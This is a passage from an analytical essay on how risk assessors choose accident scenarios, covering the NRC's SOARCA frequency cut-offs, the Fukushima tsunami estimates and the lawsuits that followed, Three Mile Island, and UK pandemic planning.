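A full assessment can contain thousands of sequences, too many for analysts to calculate in detail how the core melts and where the wind carries the release in each one. They therefore drop sequences below a chosen frequency, which again divides accidents into credible and incredible ones, but now by a numerical cutoff.

The NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, a project to estimate realistic consequences of severe accidents, used two such cut-offs. According to the NRC's *SOARCA Process, Step 1*, the team selected scenarios with a core damage frequency above 1 in 1 million per year. It lowered the threshold to 1 in 10 million for accidents that could do much more harm because the containment fails early or the release bypasses it, for example through a pipe leading out of the building. The invented small-break sequence, at 1.4 in 10 million,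 would qualify only if it involved early containment failure or a bypass.

The project returned to the two plants that Rasmussen's team had studied, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. Most of the selected scenarios were station blackouts. At Surry, the analysts also included a ruptured steam generator tube during a blackout and a broken pipe outside the containment. They found that if the staff used portable pumps and other emergency equipment as planned, they could prevent core damage, or at least delay or reduce the release. If those measures failed, the release would still be later and smaller than earlier studies had assumed, and most people nearby would have time to leave. The analysts expected almost no early deaths from radiation and a very small long-term cancer risk for each person.

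They then varied many uncertain inputs together for a long blackout at Peach Bottom. The size of the release depended most on a relief valve, which has to open and close hundreds of times as the pressure rises and falls. If the valve sticks open early, the pressure drops. If it keeps working until the core is very hot, a steam pipe may burst instead and let out more radioactive material. A working valve may therefore be worse than one that fails early, although an engineer constructing a worst case would normally assume that the valve breaks.

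Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, object that the cut-offs removed the worst accidents. People die early from radiation only if a large release reaches them before they can leave, and the accidents most likely to cause this are rare ones in which the containment fails quickly. A study that omits many of these accidents will therefore find few early deaths. The NRC replies that it wanted to know what a severe accident would probably be like, and that it set the lower threshold to keep rare accidents with very high consequences.

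The second threshold only partly meets the objection. It is ten times lower than the first, which makes sense if an early release does about ten times as much harm as a late one. But the NRC's averages for pool fires at Peach Bottom differed by a factor of 34, depending largely on whether the building held. Suppose an early containment failure is 34 times as harmful as an ordinary accident and has a frequency of 9 in 100 million. It falls below the second threshold, yet it contributes about three times as much expected harm as an ordinary accident that just meets the first. The reported results are therefore good evidence about the accidents in the study, but they don't show how bad a reactor accident can get.

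### A thousand small sequences

An analyst can make any accident disappear below a cut-off by describing it in more detail. Suppose an assessment contains 1,000 sequences with a frequency of 5 in 10 million each. All of them are below one in a million, so the analyst drops them all. Together, however, they make

1,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 5/10,000 per year

This is 500 times the cut-off, and a fleet of 100 such reactors would have an accident every 20 years on average. The 1,000 sequences might even be a single type of accident, a pipe break, which the analyst has divided by the location of the break and the order in which the valves failed. Dividing it this way doesn't change how dangerous the reactor is.

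Farmer's line has the same weakness. Some analysts estimated a reactor's total risk from the area under the line, assuming that every sequence lay below it. Okrent (1975) pointed out in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation* that this can underestimate the risk if many sequences lie close to the line. If the line allows a release of 1,000 curies once in 10,000 reactor-years, and 40 different sequences each fall just under that frequency, such a release will happen about once in 250 reactor-years.

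The remedy is to add up the frequencies of sequences before comparing them with a limit. A Canadian working group proposed this for power reactors in 1978. The applicant would list all the events, sort them into bands by the radiation dose a person would receive, and add up the frequencies within each band. In *Limit Lines for Risk*, Cox and Baybutt (1982) prefer to limit the whole curve showing how often damage exceeds each level, the kind of curve Kaplan and Garrick also recommend. Splitting a sequence doesn't change such a curve, because the pieces add up to the same total.

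In a study like the NRC's, which needs a few scenarios to calculate in detail, analysts group sequences that develop at a similar speed and leave similar safety equipment working. They apply the cut-off to each group's total frequency, then calculate one representative scenario for each group that passes. The 1,000 small pipe breaks would form one group, with a total frequency well above the cut-off.

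Grouping scenarios only works if the members of a group do similar damage. Suppose a group has a total frequency of 1 in 100,000, and most of its members release 1% of the caesium in the core. One member, with a frequency of 5 in 10 million, releases 30%. If the analyst assumes 1% for the whole group, the true expected release is about two and a half times her estimate, and the unusual member accounts for 61% of it. If she gives that member its own group, it falls below the one-in-a-million cut-off and is dropped. Twenty groups with a frequency of 4 in 10 million each would also be dropped, although their combined frequency is eight times the cut-off. An analyst who uses a cut-off should therefore state the total frequency of everything she has left out, so that readers can judge whether it is small.

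### Failures with a shared cause

The estimate of 1.4 in 10 million for the invented reactor's sequence assumes that its pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that stops both pumps, such as the same mistake in maintenance, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0023, and a third pump of the same kind would hardly lower it. Whatever stops the pumps or the valve may also tend to confuse the operators, so that they fail half the time instead of 1 time in 10. Together, these changes raise the frequency of the sequence to about 1.7 in a million. That is roughly 12 times the original estimate and above the NRC's ordinary cut-off, so whether an accident is studied at all can depend on a judgement about shared causes.

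In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission hired the Research Planning Corporation to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The company put it between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The Commission recognised that nobody knew how to estimate failures from shared causes well, and it didn't use the figures. Analysts today include shared causes explicitly, but they have little data on the rarest ones.

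### Scenarios missing from the list

A sequence that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the calculated total, and precursor studies have shown that such gaps are real.

In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists argued more broadly that the assessments American plant owners were using assumed an ideal plant, one that always meets the safety rules, has no design errors and doesn't weaken with age. It said they also assumed that the reactor vessel can't fail and that workers make fewer mistakes than they really do. It also objected that the assessments covered the core but not the spent-fuel pool. Two years later, inspectors found the damaged vessel lid at Davis-Besse.

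Risk analysts have some good replies. They take their failure rates from real plants, so the rates already include many breakdowns caused by age or poor maintenance. After the Lewis review, the NRC funded new research on earthquakes, fires and human error. The NRC Office of the Inspector General points out that the agency's policy since 1995 has been to use probabilistic risk assessment alongside design-basis accidents and several layers of protection, so a plant still has its containment if the analysts miss a scenario.

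The first reply works for faults common enough to show up in the records, but not for a design error that matters only in a severe accident. The last reply is stronger, but it depends on how the owner uses the results. If a risk assessment is wrong, an owner who added a valve because of it loses only the price of the valve, while an owner who used it to justify removing a safety system may lose the protection he needed against an accident the analysts missed.

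### Frequencies too small to check

Some assessments give frequencies of one in a million per year or less, which no operating record could confirm. At that level, the chance that the analysis is wrong may matter more than the result. Suppose the calculated frequency of core damage is one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that the analysts have missed something that happens once in 10,000 years. That possible omission adds another one in a million per year, doubling the total. Reducing the calculated figure a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would then only halve the total risk.

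The Canadian proposal of 1978 guarded against this by not letting applicants claim that their special safety systems would fail less than 1 time in 1,000, however reliable they thought the systems were. Griesmeyer and Okrent also describe the view of a British author, Bowen, who thought it pointless to set extremely low limits for disasters. He preferred to limit an individual's risk of death to one in 100,000 per year, and the owner would have to show with high confidence that the limit was met. He argued that after a disaster it would be hard to tell whether people had been unlucky or had believed an analysis that greatly underestimated the risk.

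Luxat (2013) goes further in *Accidents, "Black Swans" and Risk*, arguing that nobody can quantify the uncertainty in the frequency of very rare and severe events. He proposes moving these events out of probabilistic risk assessment and into emergency planning, where planners would prepare a response regardless of the frequency. This makes sense for evacuation routes and portable pumps, which are fairly cheap and useful in many different accidents. It is less help to an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, because each extra metre costs money and a higher wave is always possible. Emergency planners also have to choose which events to prepare for, because there are far more than any plant or town could rehearse.

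## Does the past record show how bad an accident can be? The tsunami at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) used past tsunamis to set the wave height that Fukushima Daiichi should be protected against, and revised that height several times over some 40 years. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of up to 14 metres flooded the plant, whose main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The cooling systems lost power and three reactors melted down. The plant's history is therefore a test of whether past events, suitably adjusted, show the limit of what can happen.

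| Year | Source of the figure | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Computed variations on past earthquakes in each sea area | 5.4–5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with the 1896 Sanriku earthquake moved to the sea off Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 5.4–6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | up to 14 m |

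Most of these heights come from TEPCO's own timeline, *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*. The 2008 figure and the height of the actual wave come from *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*, TRT World's report on the trial of three former executives.

### From a measured wave to a calculated one

The 1960 tsunami crossed the Pacific from Chile. TEPCO took its height on the Japanese coast, 3.122 metres, and used it without adjustment in the applications that the government approved between 1966 and 1972. The national guideline only required designers to consider tsunamis and left the calculation to them.

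In February 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a standard procedure, JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). It treats an undersea earthquake as a rectangle of rock that slips, lifting the seabed and the water above it. The main steps are these:

1. Search old documents and tide records for the tsunamis that hit the area around the plant hardest.
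2. For each one, find a fault whose calculated waves match the recorded heights. Divide the recorded height by the calculated height at every point. The geometric mean of these ratios should lie between 0.95 and 1.05, and their geometric standard deviation should be below 1.45.
3. Divide the sea into regions. Give each region a standard fault at least as strong as the one that explains its largest recorded tsunami.
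4. Vary the fault's position, its depth, the direction in which it runs, its steepness and the angle at which the rock slips. Start with the inputs that matter most, then vary the others around the worst result so far.
5. Calculate the wave that each version sends to the plant. Keep the highest and add the average high tide. (The engineer also keeps the lowest water level, because pumps that draw on the sea can run dry.)
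6. Check that the chosen wave is higher than every past tsunami at the site.

The procedure starts with a replay of a past event and searches over its parameters. JSCE found that it gave waves twice as high as the historical ones on average. TEPCO applied it at once and got wave heights of 5.4 to 5.7 metres. It then raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight. Despite the margin JSCE had found, the 2011 wave was about two and a half times as high as TEPCO's upper figure.

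### The input that nobody varied

The procedure failed at step 3, before the variation began. The society assumed that on the Pacific coast, where great earthquakes recur, the largest one in each region had probably already happened. It didn't vary the magnitude directly and expected the variation of the other inputs to cover the uncertainty in magnitude. The amount of slip follows from the magnitude, so step 4 kept that amount fixed too and varied only the slip's angle.

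The society's list included the 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, with a magnitude of 7.9. It had no tsunami source further out, in the part of the deep trench opposite the plant, because, according to TEPCO, nobody knew of a tsunami that had started there.

Magnitude M is tied to the size of the fault by

log₁₀(μLWD) = 1.5M + 9.1

where μ is the stiffness of the rock, L and W are the fault's length and width, and D is the slip. Going from magnitude 7.9 to 9.0, the magnitude of the 2011 earthquake, multiplies the left-hand product by about 45. The society also offers a rough formula for a first screening, which for the Pacific side puts the typical height on the worst-hit stretch of coast at

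H = 10^(0.5M − 3.3) metres

Its other formulas imply that the highest single point is about twice that.

| Magnitude | Typical height on the worst-hit coast | Highest single point |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 (off Fukushima, 1938) | 4.5 m | 8.9 m |
| 8.3 (Sanriku, 1896) | 7.1 m | 14 m |
| 9.0 (2011) | 16 m | 32 m |

The formula ignores the shape of the seabed and the coast, so it can't give the wave height at a particular plant. But it shows that the change in magnitude alone raises the wave by a factor of about 3.5, whereas the society's whole procedure only doubled the historical heights on average. The search left out that change, and as with any search, a finer grid of angles and depths would not have made up for the omission.

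The historical record was also too short to justify the assumption. The oldest earthquake in the society's list for these waters dates from 1677, 325 years before the method came out. In its later account, JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), the society refers to the 2011 tsunami as a once-in-a-thousand-years event. If such a wave has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the chance that a 325-year record contains none is

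(1 − 1/1,000)³²⁵ ≈ 72%

The record was therefore likely to be empty even if the danger was real. By the rule of three, 325 years without such a wave rule out only rates above 3/325, or roughly one a century. A wave with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 has about a 4% chance of arriving during a plant's 40-year working life, which is far above the frequencies at which nuclear engineers usually call an accident incredible.

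A region's next great earthquake can be larger than any on record, even if the record includes several. If the n known earthquakes and the next one are independent and come from the same distribution, the next is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest. With three on record, that chance is 1 in 4.

### Moving the 1896 earthquake south

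Five months after the society published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion took a different view of where great earthquakes could occur. It treated the trench from northern Sanriku down to Boso, near Tokyo, as a single zone. On this view, an earthquake like the one off Sanriku in 1896 could also happen further south, off Fukushima.

The society's own list gave this some support. In its fault for 1896, the rock slips 9.7 metres at shallow depth, and in its fault for 1677, at the southern end of the zone, 6.5 metres. The figure for 1938 is 2.3 metres. Fukushima lies between the 1896 and 1677 faults. An engineer could read the gap between them as a place where such earthquakes don't happen, or as one where the last happened too long ago for anyone to have recorded it.

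The society began to study the question in 2003 with a probabilistic method that could give each view a weight, and TEPCO presented a trial of that method at a conference in 2006. The regulator then told plant owners to recheck their plants against a revised earthquake guide, which dealt explicitly with tsunamis. TEPCO made its trial calculation as part of that work, between April and October 2008. It moved the 1896 earthquake to a position off Fukushima, much like moving a storm from one river basin to another, and kept the magnitude of 8.3 from the society's list. The calculation gave a wave of up to 15.7 metres.

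TEPCO didn't adopt the figure. It asked the society to review the choice of earthquake sources, kept using the 2002 method, and in 2009 calculated heights of 5.4 to 6.1 metres. In its timeline, TEPCO marks the 2008 work as "under consideration" until March 2011. The timeline gives heights for 2002 and 2009 but not for the trial calculation, which is an odd omission in a document meant to explain what the company knew.

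TEPCO's estimate of 15.7 metres was close to the actual 14 partly by luck. Its engineers had based the estimate on the 1896 fault, which measures 210 by 50 kilometres. The 2011 earthquake broke an area of about 500 by 200 kilometres, more than nine times as large. The estimate was good enough for deciding whether water could reach the buildings, but it may not have been for working out which side of the site would flood first, and this later mattered in court.

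### Sand from the year 869

Geologists had a second line of evidence in the sand that the Jogan tsunami of 869 left far inland on the plains north of the plant. In 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper on the faults that might have caused that tsunami, and the company also ran preliminary calculations for it. The paper, published in April 2009, concluded that researchers needed more surveys to identify the fault.

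In the summer of 2009, a working group reviewing TEPCO's interim report raised the Jogan earthquake, and TEPCO explained the matter to the regulator in August and September. Over the winter of 2009–10, TEPCO looked for sand left by the Jogan tsunami and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. It published the result in January 2011 and briefed the regulator in March, the month of the disaster.

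Sand deposits make the record much longer. A record from 869 to 2011 has a 68% chance of containing at least one thousand-year wave, compared with 28% for the society's 325 years. But the evidence is less exact, because a wave doesn't leave sand everywhere it reaches, and erosion or ploughing can later remove it. The lack of sand in the south was therefore only weak evidence that the wave had not reached that area.

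The 2002 method made poor use of evidence like this. Its final check compares the design wave with recorded heights, and JSCE allowed engineers to leave out any tsunami with no recorded heights near the plant. The rule is sensible for testing a computer program, because the test needs exact heights, but it tends to exclude the oldest tsunamis, where the rarest waves are most likely to be found.

### Could TEPCO have prevented it?

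People who call the accident preventable point mainly to the three years after the trial calculation. At the executives' trial, prosecutors argued that they had attended meetings where experts warned how high a tsunami was likely to be, and had seen data showing that a wave above 10 metres could cut the power and cause a major accident. In 2012, a parliamentary investigation called the disaster man-made and blamed a culture of "reflexive obedience". The same year, James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, argued that TEPCO had paid too little attention to signs of very large tsunamis in the region. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report criticised misguided faith in the safety of nuclear power and unclear responsibilities among regulators.

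TEPCO argues that the calculation was hypothetical. Its engineers had taken an earthquake from elsewhere and placed it off Fukushima, where no similar one had been recorded, because a government body thought one could happen there. That body hadn't specified a fault for that stretch. The executives told the court that the data were unreliable and that they believed the responsible staff had taken suitable measures. "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure," one of them, Ichiro Takekuro, said at the trial.

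This defence is stronger than it looks in hindsight. TEPCO did spend money in response to results it regarded as established, as in 2002, and asking the specialists who had written the standard method was a reasonable first step. Anyone can construct a scenario by moving a past disaster to a new place, and no owner could build against them all. The defence is weaker as an excuse for having no protection while the specialists deliberated.

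Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an engineer in 2008 gave the headquarters only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and thought that, if it was right, such a wave would reach the plant once in 500 years. The chance of a flood is then

1/10 × 1/500 = 1/5,000 per year

At the $100 billion per accident that Wheatley and colleagues assumed, the expected loss is $20 million a year. That might not justify a huge sea wall, but it would probably justify watertight doors on the generator rooms and a spare generator up the hill. A manager could have acted in 2008 by asking how much it was worth spending in the meantime, instead of waiting to find out whether the scenario was credible.

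### What the courts decided

The courts have mostly sided with the executives and the state. In September 2019, the Tokyo District Court acquitted the three executives of professional negligence over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients after the evacuation. According to TRT World, the presiding judge said the verdict depended on whether they could have predicted the tsunami. Higher courts upheld the acquittals, with the final ruling in March 2025.

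In a civil case brought by TEPCO's shareholders, however, a court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company ¥13 trillion. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* recounts that the Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025 because it found that the executives couldn't reasonably have predicted such a large wave.

Evacuees have also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act. In March 2018, the Tokyo District Court held both responsible and found that better precautions could have prevented the disaster. In June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that a wall designed for the estimated wave would not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction. One judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented, partly because watertight buildings might have kept the equipment dry.

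Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court majority. In December 2023, the Tokyo High Court reversed the 2018 finding against the state. A lawyer for the evacuees called the judgment a "copy and paste" of the Supreme Court's, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. On 22 January 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine more group cases. Xinhua's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that the Osaka District Court ruled on 2 September that the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the state had regulated TEPCO. In the latest judgment, on 28 October 2026, the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay ¥63 million to 212 people. It again dismissed the claim against the state, this time because the state had already obliged the company to take suitable measures, as SBS's *일본 법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마 원전 피해 주민 212명에 5억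 원 배상* reports.

Neither set of rulings settles which scenario TEPCO should have studied. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate victims whether or not it was careless, so the orders to pay aren't evidence of negligence. The acquittals aren't evidence that the 2008 scenario was a bad one either, because a criminal court needs much stronger proof of foreseeability than an engineer needs to justify a precaution such as a watertight door. The Supreme Court's reasoning about the wall is more relevant, because it implies that a wall of the right height for one particular earthquake isn't enough if it is the only defence.

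### What changed in 2016

JSCE accepted in 2016 that its members' knowledge and judgement had fallen short. They had used the largest recorded tsunami as the benchmark because the science was young, and had expected to add new findings as these came in. The new edition still includes calculations for chosen scenarios, but adds several things:

- A probabilistic analysis of wave heights lets an engineer give a disputed earthquake a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it.
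- Assessors also consider tsunamis with causes other than earthquakes. The 2002 method excluded landslides, volcanoes and meteorites.
- They calculate the force of the water and the effects of sand and floating debris as well as the water level.
- They assume that a wave may exceed the design height, and plan for that with watertight openings, backup equipment and evacuation.

The last change is perhaps the most important. The society considered the lack of preparation for a wave above the design height at least as serious a failing as the underestimated height. An engineer can ask what happens if seawater fills the basement and all power is lost without knowing which earthquake caused the flood. TEPCO could have constructed this worst case in 1966, and the Reactor Safety Study warned of such blackouts in 1975.

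The 2016 edition leaves the tsunami conditions to be chosen for each plant instead of setting one maximum for all of them, so someone still has to judge where a great earthquake could occur and how strong it could be. Since 2013, a revised law has required existing plants to keep up with new knowledge, which makes it harder to leave a result under consideration for years.

No method protects against owners who choose the inputs to get the result they want. In January 2026, it emerged that Chubu Electric had cherry-picked the data behind the level of earthquake shaking it assumed for its Hamaoka plant, where it wanted to restart two reactors. According to Jiji Press' *Court Finds Hamaoka Reactor Restart Unlikely after Scandal*, the company withdrew its applications in September.

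### A failure of method or a failure to act?

The replay of the Chile tsunami failed to show the danger, and so did the 2002 search, which was limited by the same kind of record. The altered replay of 2008 gave the clearest warning, because moving one earthquake was enough to put water over the site. The sand from the 869 tsunami gave an earlier but vaguer warning. The probabilistic method was the best suited to handling disagreement among experts, but it was still under development, and TEPCO treated it as a research project. Past events were therefore useful at Fukushima as starting points for scenarios in which they were moved or enlarged, but it was misleading to treat them as the worst that could happen.

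Engineers could still gather some of the evidence needed to judge how much the method is to blame. They could run the 2002 procedure with only the records available in 1895, see whether it covers the heights of the 1896 tsunami, and repeat this for every other great tsunami on the list. If it often fell short, the method was unsound before any manager at TEPCO had to make a decision.

Evidence of a failure to act would be in different records. Memos and budgets from 2008 to 2011 could show whether managers doubted the 15.7-metre estimate before or after they learned what a wall would cost. TEPCO's response can also be fairly compared with those of other plant owners on the same coast, who had the same government opinion. The most useful evidence would be a simulation of the 2011 flood against the defences that the 2008 estimate might have prompted: a wall alone, a wall with watertight generator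 rooms, and a generator on high ground. If the wall alone fails in the simulation but the other two defences work, TEPCO could have prevented the meltdowns by acting on the scenario it already had.

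## Does preparing for the worst case cover lesser accidents? Three Mile Island and pandemic planning

Unlike TEPCO, which prepared for too small a wave, American reactor designers in the 1970s prepared for a very large accident, the complete rupture of the biggest pipe. They tended to assume that a plant that could survive this would also survive a smaller leak. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tested that assumption, and Covid-19 later tested a similar one that British officials had made about influenza.

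### A valve that stuck open

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling circuit of the plant's second reactor, and a relief valve opened as intended. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

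Emergency pumps started automatically. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the circuit under pressure. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level rose even though the circuit was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods, and part of it melted.

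The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve open. The containment worked, and only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while 7.5 million stayed in the cooling circuit alone. The owner still lost the reactor, and the Commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion even if the reactor could be repaired.

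### Why the large break didn't cover the small one

The Kemeny Commission thought that regulators and the industry had made the natural mistake of believing that if they could control the worst equipment failure, they needn't worry much about lesser accidents. They had taken the worst failure to be the rupture of a huge pipe and studied it very thoroughly. But large and small accidents need different responses. After a large break, the plant has to react so quickly that designers leave everything to automatic equipment. A small leak can develop over hours, and the outcome may depend on what people decide to do.

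The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident much worse. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the Commission that engineers had seen the operator as a force for good, so "if you discounted him, it was a measure of conservatism". They thought leaving operators out made a scenario more severe, because operators could only help. It was in fact a mild assumption in a scenario that everyone thought was severe, rather like the undamaged containment in the generalized accident of 1960.

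The control room was also poorly suited to a slow accident. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators couldn't silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Instruments showed the pressure and temperature, but none showed directly that, at those readings, the water was turning to steam. The Kemeny Commission suggests that the designers may have been thinking of large breaks, which give operators little time to act.

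One of the Commission's examples is hydrogen, which forms when very hot fuel cladding reacts with steam. When the plant applied for its licence, the owner stated that hydrogen in the containment would not reach a significant level for weeks after a large break, and the NRC agreed. Three Mile Island was a smaller accident, but enough hydrogen formed within 10 hours to burn or explode. The pressure in the containment jumped by 28 pounds per square inch, nearly twice normal atmospheric pressure.

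Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer who sat on the Commission, disputes this example in *Supplemental View*. He points out that an analysis of any break, large or small, will predict a lot of hydrogen if the emergency cooling is cut as far as it was at Three Mile Island. He is right that the size of the break wasn't the cause. The large-break analysis was reassuring because it assumed that the cooling would keep running. But that assumption is much easier to defend for an accident that ends before anyone can touch the controls, so analysts who concentrated on large breaks had little reason to question it.

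### What each approach offered beforehand

The clearest warning came on 24 September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressure fell, the level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The incident did no serious harm, partly because the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so its fuel gave off far less decay heat than it would have at full power. The operators also closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An assessor who replayed the incident under exactly these conditions would therefore have found no serious harm.

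Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that if the same thing had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions. In January 1978, an NRC official also pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at another power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed how the water level could rise while the pressure fell. His work reached the supplier, the NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but none of them passed the warning on to plant owners.

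In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, has tried to explain why both crews made the same mistake. He writes that the supplier did train operators for small leaks, but only from the water-filled part of the circuit, where a leak makes the level and the pressure fall together. The trainers didn't understand that a leak from the steam at the top of the pressuriser would make them move in opposite directions. He adds that the trainers stressed not overfilling the circuit so strongly that an operator who broke this rule would fail the certification exam.

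Derivan has an interest in blaming the training, since his own crew shut off the pumps. But he counts about a dozen operators at two plants who did the same, which is hard to explain as individual carelessness. If he is right, paying more attention to small leaks would not have been enough. The supplier had used one kind of small leak to represent them all, and its analysis did not cover another kind that might have been no larger.

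Planning for the constructed worst case had given the plant its containment and emergency pumps, but it hadn't prepared anyone to use the pumps properly. The single-failure rule covers broken equipment, not operators who turn down working pumps.

A search over break sizes would probably also have missed the danger. The stuck valve would not have damaged the core with the pumps at full flow, so the analyst would have had to vary the flow too. Someone first had to suggest varying it, as with the invented reactor whose operators switch off the pump, and the Davis-Besse incident was a good reason to do so.

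WASH-1400, a probabilistic study published in 1975, correctly ranked small breaks above large ones. The Kemeny Commission says that, on the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had accumulated. This can hardly apply to the core damage, because the study's best estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years gives only about a 2% chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years. The claim is more plausible for the leak.

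The NRC could have combined WASH-1400, which gave it a reason to study small leaks, with Davis-Besse, which showed how operators might mishandle one. But it had made no systematic use of WASH-1400 in its design reviews.

### Was it a failure of prediction?

Pigford accepts that small breaks needed more analysis and planning, but he objects to treating the accident as a surprise. He writes that engineers had already predicted and analysed accidents of this type, so he sees no basis for new fears about reactors. He emphasises that the equipment protected the public, and cites the Commission's staff, who calculated that the containment would have survived even a meltdown.

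The warnings from Davis-Besse and the results of WASH-1400 support his first point, but they also make the failure to act harder to excuse. The Commission complains of a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues but didn't follow them through to a solution. The choice of scenario probably contributed to this. An owner had to satisfy the NRC about the large break to get a licence, but nobody had to act on a ranking in a research study or a supplier's internal memo. Pigford himself says that safety analysts had paid too little attention to the operators' ability to defeat the safety system.

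His second point is a good argument for the worst-case method. Planning for a severe accident had produced a containment strong enough for this one, although the method did not work for the operators' decisions.

### Ready for flu, ready for anything?

British officials planned for pandemics in a similar way. In the national risk assessment, they constructed a "reasonable worst-case scenario" to represent each group of related risks. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains that this scenario had to be challenging but plausible, and typical enough of the consequences to plan from. It also had to be likely enough, so in 2014 and 2016 officials left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years.

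For pandemics, officials chose influenza. There had been three influenza pandemics in the 20th century, so they put the chance of another at 3% a year. Experts throughout the Western world advised that pandemic influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health. The risk assessments also included a far smaller scenario for a new infectious disease other than influenza.

| Assessment | Deaths in the influenza scenario | Deaths in the other new disease scenario |
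|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The smaller scenario was based on SARS, a coronavirus that caused an outbreak in 2002–03. In 2019, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control such an outbreak. They had no scenario for a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza and expected the influenza plan to cover one, an approach they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

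That plan dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if there was no effective treatment. For the UK's 67 million people in 2020, this gives

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The plan also assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it was mostly about coping with the sick and the dead, including up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. It didn't prepare the country to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them on a large scale, although health officials did this routinely in small outbreaks of dangerous diseases.

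The mistake resembles the one at Three Mile Island. Reactor designers paid little attention to operators because they could do little in a large break. British planners likewise neglected contact tracing, which they thought would do little against pandemic influenza. In both cases, the worst case seemed too fast or overwhelming for one kind of response to help, but that response turned out to matter in a different emergency. Covid-19 killed fewer people in the UK than the influenza scenario allowed for, but the government had to improvise its main countermeasures, including lockdowns.

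### What the Inquiry concluded, and the defence

Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She accepts that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk and still is. But she considers that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, and calls its absence from the risk assessments a fundamental error. The assessments had repeatedly referred to a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, received no such document, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

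Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that planning to deal with the effects of a pandemic instead of trying to prevent them was a bigger mistake than choosing influenza as the scenario. He was responsible for the plan for 18 months before the pandemic, so he may prefer to blame a doctrine he inherited. Still, his argument shows a limit to what extra scenarios can do, because a coronavirus scenario would have been of little use if officials had again treated the deaths as inevitable.

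Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, defended the system. She said it wasn't reasonable to plan for everything and that her staff didn't have the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. The idea was to use a severe scenario to work out what capabilities the country needed, and then adapt them quickly to whatever happened. Many preparations for influenza would be useful against any respiratory disease. Hospitals would need extra beds whatever the disease, and essential services would have to keep running with many staff ill.

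Hallett commends the 2011 plan for considering society and the economy as well as health, and accepts that preparing for influenza might in principle have helped with other diseases. But the government largely abandoned the plan when Covid-19 arrived. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that ministers found the plan inadequate, but weaker evidence of how much its individual preparations helped.

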